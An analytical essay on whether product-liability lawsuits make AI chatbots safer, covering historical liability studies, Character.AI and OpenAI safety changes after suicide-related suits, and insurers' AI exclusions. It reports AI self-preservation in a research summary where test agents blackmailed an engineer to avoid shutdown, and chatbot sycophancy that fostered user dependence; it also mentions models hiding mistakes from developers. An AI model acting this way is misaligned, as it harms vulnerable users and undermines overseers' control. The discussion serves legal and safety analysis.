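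Still, the study is good evidence against a general claim that liability can't influence consumers. Even people who already risked their lives took more care when they could no longer sue. But pilots are trained and know that flying at night is dangerous. They probably also knew about the law, since their associations had lobbied for it when manufacturers were leaving the industry and pilots wanted new planes. The pharmacy customer doesn't know which answers are dangerous and has probably never thought about whom she could sue. Logue's claim therefore remains plausible for her, but less so for a hospital or a pharmacy chain that chooses a model with its lawyers' help. Such a business might test the model less if it could always recover its losses from the developer.

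Liability can also reduce safety by raising prices. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, attribute a 90% fall in sales of new small aircraft to the growth in liability costs. Some people kept flying old planes, which Nelson and Drews estimate raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Others bought homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Liability was probably not the only reason sales fell, since the early 1980s also brought a deep recession and high interest rates. A similar effect is plausible for chatbots. If liability made commercial chatbots expensive or less likely to answer, some users would download a model without safeguards.

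### Research and new products

Companies could respond to liability by inventing safer products or by giving up on risky ones. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found signs of both among manufacturers. When liability costs were low or moderate, companies that faced higher costs did more product research and introduced more new products. At very high costs, the effect was negative. For the average company, liability raised research spending relative to company size by 15%. This is the most direct evidence that liability could lead AI developers to do more safety research, but it is weak because research spending can also go into making a product faster or cheaper.

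The danger of very high liability costs is clearest in medical implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines what happened when companies that supplied polymers for implants suddenly faced a much greater risk of being sued. Some stopped supplying implant makers, since a company that sells plastic to many industries loses little by refusing to sell to one. Implant innovation fell sharply compared with other technologies over the same period, while patents on polymers, which the study used to measure the effect on suppliers, showed no significant change.

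The developer of a general-purpose model may be in the same position. If it earns little from the pharmacy chain's license but could owe millions to the chain's customers, its easiest precaution is to forbid medical uses. Only a few developers make the best models, so the chain might not find a good replacement. This is another reason to make the chain pay first and to hold the developer liable mainly for problems that only it can fix. However, innovation is a poor measure of safety, because some of the implants that nobody developed would have saved lives and others might have injured patients.

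A newer study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo 2026), suggests that lawsuits have narrower effects. After a suit against a leading maker of medical devices, both the defendant and its competitors introduced fewer new products in the same category of device. The study found no decline in other categories and no slowdown in patenting, so the companies seem to have kept doing research. By analogy, suits over companion chatbots might lead developers to release fewer companions without slowing their work on coding tools. The study doesn't establish whether the devices introduced after a suit were safer.

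*Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*, a review published by the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that liability could also discourage some products that would have prevented injuries. Courts find new products harder to judge than familiar ones, and juries may be harsher toward an unfamiliar risk even when the product is safer overall. A chatbot that catches many of a pharmacist's mistakes but occasionally invents a dose could face this bias, because the customers it protected will never appear in court.

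### Where chatbots differ

Chatbot developers can fix their products much faster than aircraft manufacturers can. In 1994 the average small plane was more than 20 years old, and a manufacturer could be sued over one it had built in the 1940s. Damages for such a crash came far too late to improve the design. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can correct a dangerous answer for every user at once, so liability should produce more safety per dollar of damages than it did for aircraft. This advantage doesn't extend to models with published weights, because the developer can't correct the copies other people hold.

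Rapid updates also make the effect of liability harder to measure. Fishback could compare states because a mine in Virginia could change while one in another state stayed the same. A developer that changes its model because of a California law may well change it for everyone, in which case a comparison between states would show no difference even if the law had worked. There are also too few major developers for the kind of statistical analysis Viscusi and Moore did on manufacturers.

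The studies of mines and planes also depended on reliable counts of deaths and crashes, which don't exist for chatbot injuries. After states introduced workers' compensation, reports of nonfatal accidents rose enormously, partly because workers now had a reason to report them. The same would probably happen if chatbot users could claim compensation without proving fault, and chatbots would seem to become more dangerous even if they were improving. Workplace researchers reduce this problem by counting only deaths, which are hard to hide. That helps less with chatbots, because the parties in many of the lawsuits dispute whether the chatbot was a cause of the death.

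Mental injuries are even harder to count, and none of these studies measured them. The drop in machinery deaths under workers' compensation doesn't show that the same rule would prevent delusions or emotional dependence. An employer can see that a blade has no guard, but a developer may not know which of its chatbot's behaviors harms a lonely user over several months.

Researchers who study chatbots have an advantage over those who study mines, because they can ask successive versions of a chatbot the same questions and count the unsafe answers without waiting for anyone to be hurt. But models improve for many reasons, so researchers would still have to work out how much of any improvement was due to liability.

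## How AI companies and insurers have responded, and what that does for alignment

Since October 2024, Character Technologies and OpenAI have changed their chatbots several times, sometimes on the day a family sued. The timing does not show that the lawsuits caused the changes, because reporters, regulators and legislators were also pressing the companies about the same deaths. Some of the changes make the model itself behave better, while others only limit who can use it.

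### Character.AI's limits on minors

Character Technologies announced new restrictions on the day Megan Garcia sued it. They were meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A company is unlikely to design and test such restrictions in a day, so the work probably began earlier. The suit, or the news coverage of it, may have affected only the timing of the announcement.

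A year later, on October 29, 2025, the company went much further and said it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it would limit teenagers to two hours of chat a day at first, and then to less. Fortune (2025) reports that the company also introduced an age-checking system and planned to let teenagers keep making videos and stories with the characters.

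By then several families had sued, and Judge Conway had let most of Garcia's claims proceed. But Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) mentions growing pressure from lawmakers as well as the suits. California had enacted SB 243 that month, and the day before Character.AI's announcement a group of senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors. SB 243 doesn't require companies to exclude teenagers, so it can't fully explain the company's decision. The lawsuits or the threat of a federal ban might explain it.

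The ban protects teenagers only if the company can identify them, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports doubts about how it would do so. The ban does not protect adults. It may also have hurt some teenagers. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that a Berkeley bioethics professor warned some might harm themselves when they lost their companions. The company reduced teenagers' hours gradually and gave users lists of other forums and mental health resources.

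### OpenAI before and after the Raine suit

OpenAI made some of its changes before anyone had sued it over a death. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. In early August it released GPT-5 and published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which says that the company does not aim to hold users' attention. It also says that OpenAI tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly. A lonely user's dependence would also raise that number. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT* (2025) links the August changes to reports of users who had suffered delusions, dependency and emotional crises.

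The Raines sued on August 26. OpenAI responded within hours of the news, according to the newsletter The Peak. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had meant to wait for its next major update before sharing more, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to do so now. Public events clearly affected the timing of the post, but they can't explain all of the safety work, because OpenAI reported that GPT-5, which it had released before the suit, gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o.

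OpenAI also admitted that its safety training can degrade in long conversations. ChatGPT might direct a user to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards. The software that blocks dangerous content had let some through because it rated the content as less serious than it was.

The next week, OpenAI promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* to add parental controls within a month. It also said it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The controls arrived in September. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set quiet hours, and receive alerts about high-risk conversations without seeing the full transcript, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. That month, the Federal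 Trade Commission demanded information about companion chatbots from OpenAI and other companies, and Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to the Senate. On the day of the hearing, OpenAI said it was building a system to predict which users are under 18. It began using the system in January 2026.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though these groups overlap. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. At that size, 0.15% is about 1.35 million people.

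OpenAI had also retrained GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new version than from GPT-4o. But across mental health topics, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about which answers were undesirable.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model that many of the suits concern, from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, but restored it for paying customers within days after users who were attached to it protested. It finally withdrew the model in February 2026. By then OpenAI had newer models and said that very few people still chose GPT-4o, so it might have withdrawn the model even if no one had sued.

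| Date | Change | Stage of the litigation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI restricts sexual conversations with minors | Garcia sues the same day | News coverage of Setzer's death |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws a flattering update | No suit yet over a death linked to ChatGPT | Users' complaints |
| August 2025 | OpenAI describes its safeguards and their failures | The Raines sue the same day | Earlier plans, months of press reports |
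| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls | One month after the Raines' suit | Federal inquiry, Senate hearing |
| October 2025 | OpenAI reports on its retrained model | Seven more suits follow in November | Work already under way, press reports |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors | Garcia's suit is heading for trial | Proposed federal ban, new California law |
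| January 2026 | OpenAI starts predicting users' ages | Garcia's suit settles | Regulators, competition for parents' trust |
| February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT | A court coordinates the California suits | Few remaining users, newer models |

These explanations are hard to separate because suits also put pressure on companies through the press and legislatures. The Raines' complaint gave reporters details of their son's conversations, and two of the parents who sued testified to the Senate. The dates are good evidence that suits affect when companies announce changes, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI would not have changed its model without them, since it had begun to reduce sycophancy months earlier.

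Later changes dealt with the problem of long conversations. In February 2026, OpenAI said it had new tests that simulate them. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates that help ChatGPT notice risks that build gradually. OpenAI also lets adults name a trusted contact for safety alerts, an idea it had raised on the day the Raines sued.

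### What insurers exclude and what they cover

Whether insurance strengthens or weakens the effect of liability depends on whether insurers charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them.

Some insurers are preparing to stop covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest applies to bodily injury, property damage, and a category of other injuries that normally includes defamation. According to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition covers any model trained on data that can create text, images, audio, video or code. It would therefore include the pharmacy's chatbot. The insurer Berkley has written an even wider exclusion for policies covering professional mistakes and company directors' decisions.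 It applies even when a business fails to notice that somebody else's content came from AI.

Nobody seems to know how many insurers use AI exclusion clauses. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them. Until an insurer adds one, an ordinary liability policy may cover injuries caused by chatbots because it doesn't mention them.

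An exclusion's effect on the pharmacy customer depends on the size of the business. A national chain would have to pay her from its own funds, which gives it more reason to have the chatbot look up drug labels. A single shop might be unable to pay a judgment, which would leave her with nothing and the shop with less reason to pay for the lookup. Exclusions also weaken Justice Traynor's argument for strict liability, which assumed that a business can insure against the injuries it causes.

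Marsh, a broker that arranges insurance for businesses, opposes broad AI exclusions. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that Marsh's chief executive said there have been very few claims so far. Another Marsh executive argued that it will often be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. For example, if a pharmacist gives bad advice after reading an AI-written summary, the insurer and the pharmacy could argue for years about whether the injury arose out of AI. Marsh has a commercial interest in broad coverage, but this objection seems right.

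Other insurers see chatbot errors as a new market. In May 2025, several insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering businesses sued by customers or others because an AI tool underperformed. Armilla, which developed the policies, says in *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025) that they pay damages and legal fees. But The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* explains that they pay only if the chatbot performs well below expectations. An insurance specialist quoted by GARP, an association of risk managers, compares this to a performance guarantee.

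That condition could exclude the case philosophers find hardest. Suppose the insurer expects the pharmacy's chatbot to give an unsafe answer once in 1,000 questions, and the chatbot errs at exactly that rate. If one of those answers injures someone, the insurer might not pay, because the chatbot performed as expected. A careful company would then have no cover for the injuries that happen despite its care, even though strict liability would make it pay for them.

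The clearest example of insurers requiring safety work involves ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents and had to earn a certificate called AIUC-1 to get coverage. The certification puts a system through more than 5,000 simulations of attacks and failures, including invented answers, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. In ElevenLabs' announcement, a founder of the company behind the certificate said that it "requires the guardrail that would prevent real-world incidents". The arrangement does at least make insurance depend on testing, but both companies profit from the founder's statement, and checking it will take years of insurance claims data.

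### Access limits, filters and retraining

Companies can make a chatbot less likely to injure someone without changing its model. They can limit access, as Character.AI did by banning minors and OpenAI did with parental controls, or add filters and monitoring around the model. OpenAI blocks some answers, sends alerts to parents, and has people review conversations in which a user seems to be planning violence. The reviewers may tell the police about an imminent threat to others, but in August 2025 OpenAI said it did not report users at risk of suicide, to respect their privacy.

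Retraining is the only one of these measures that counts as alignment in the strict sense, because it changes what the model itself tends to do. Replacing GPT-4o with a less sycophantic model has a similar effect for users, though GPT-4o's own tendencies stay the same. The distinction is a little blurry in practice, because a company can combine several models and filters in one chatbot, and users see only the result.

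If a filter and a retrained model prevent the same number of injuries, they save the company the same amount in damages, so it will choose the cheaper one. But these measures fail in different ways. An age limit doesn't protect a 48-year-old, a filter can miss a danger its designers didn't think of, and anyone who downloads a model with published weights can run it without the filter. A model that has really learned not to encourage delusions should do better in situations nobody tested.

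Access limits and filters help a company more in court than retraining does, because the company can easily prove that they exist. Character Technologies can show a jury that it bars minors from open-ended chats, but it would need experts to show that retraining had made a character safer. Negligence law rewards precautions that courts can see, so it probably pushes companies somewhat toward limits and filters. OpenAI adopted both but also put considerable effort into retraining, so liability evidently doesn't prevent work on the model.

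### Whether retraining fixes related behavior

If a family sues over a conversation about suicide and the developer responds by training its model on thousands of similar conversations, the model may still handle a user's paranoia badly. Research at Anthropic gives some reason to expect this.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied misbehavior in older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. In fictional tests, a model working as an agent sometimes did something unethical to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on examples where it behaved well. This reduced misbehavior on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples to about 1%.

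But training directly on cases like the test didn't improve results on separate automated audits, which looked for bad behavior in other situations. The researchers consider this dangerous, because a developer loses a warning sign while most of the problem remains. They got better results by training the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. This was just as effective on the original tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit.

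Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, describes the same difficulty more generally in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that training a model to handle one kind of harm may not carry over to others. OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm, and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 77% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The same model did so in 27% of conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, and in 50% of those about emotional reliance. After OpenAI worked on each problem, the scores rose to 91%, 92% and 97% respectively. The tests may not be equally hard,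 so the first set of scores doesn't prove that the earlier training failed to carry over. But OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its first safeguards gave priority to acute self-harm. It gave the example that ChatGPT might not have recognized the danger if a user who had not slept for two nights enthusiastically announced that he was invincible and could drive around the clock.

A developer that fixes only the behavior named in a lawsuit may leave related behavior unchanged. The evidence is still indirect, because Kutasov and colleagues tested agents in invented dilemmas, not chatbots talking to distressed people. Nobody appears to have run the same experiment on the behavior described in the suits. Kutasov and colleagues also think direct training is sensible for some narrow problems. A wrong answer about two medicines may be one of these, since a developer could correct it without changing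 the model's character. The developer would then have to check whether the model still made similar mistakes about other medicines.

### Why lawsuits might still reward alignment

Sycophancy is a broad tendency, and the suits now give companies a financial reason to reduce it, even if that disappoints some users. According to Bernard and Hendrix, eight states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion in their complaints as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to make them more dependent. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that competition for customers wouldn't reduce sycophancy by itself, because some users preferred the model that families now blame for deaths.

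A company that expects many suits also has reason to look for a general fix. If each correction covers one behavior, the next family will sue over another, and the company will pay again. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that the general fix can also be cheaper. Such work is getting easier to automate. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working by itself, improved models' scores on tests for all ten kinds of alignment failure it worked on, without making the models less capable. However, Anthropic cautions that such tests only approximate real behavior, and it didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

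Discovery could make narrow fixes risky in court. The states already rely on whistleblowers and others inside OpenAI to argue that it knew of dangers and released models without enough testing. If internal documents showed that a developer had tested only the behavior from the last lawsuit, the next family's lawyers could call that careless. Anthropic's research helps those lawyers, because a developer can't easily claim to be surprised by a problem that another developer has publicly described.

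These arguments are fairly strong for sycophancy and for responses to people in distress, where there are victims and transcripts, but weaker for alignment failures that haven't hurt anyone yet. If a model learns to hide its mistakes from its developer, no customer can sue until the concealment causes an injury, and by then the model may be widely used.

### Whether companies now publish more about risks

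Nobody seems to have measured whether AI companies disclose more or less than they did before the suits. Some individual cases suggest they disclose more, and others suggest they disclose less.

Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published estimates of how many of its users were suicidal or psychotic, along with a low score for a model it had released that summer. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. Companies have kept publishing unwelcome results about other risks. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than an earlier model's, and Anthropic's investigations of cyberattacks that its own models carried out. Other pressures may explain some of these disclosures, since California has required the largest developers to publish safety information since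 January 2026.

OpenAI reported that unsatisfactory answers had become 65% to 80% less common in several areas, but it didn't say how common they were in real conversations before or after, which would be especially useful information for an injured user. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. OpenAI explains that these conversations are rare and hard to measure. That may be the only reason it left the numbers out, but a company worried about lawsuits would also have a reason to omit them, as any other defendant would.

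The eight states are already using OpenAI's own disclosure about the Hugging Face incident against it. American evidence law generally bars plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that the defendant had been careless, since people would otherwise hesitate to make repairs. The rule gives less protection to a company that publishes what was wrong, because courts often admit reports even when they exclude the repair itself. California, where a judge is handling most of the suits against OpenAI, doesn't apply the rule to strict product liability, so a family there could try to show the jury OpenAI's retrained model as evidence that a safer design was possible.
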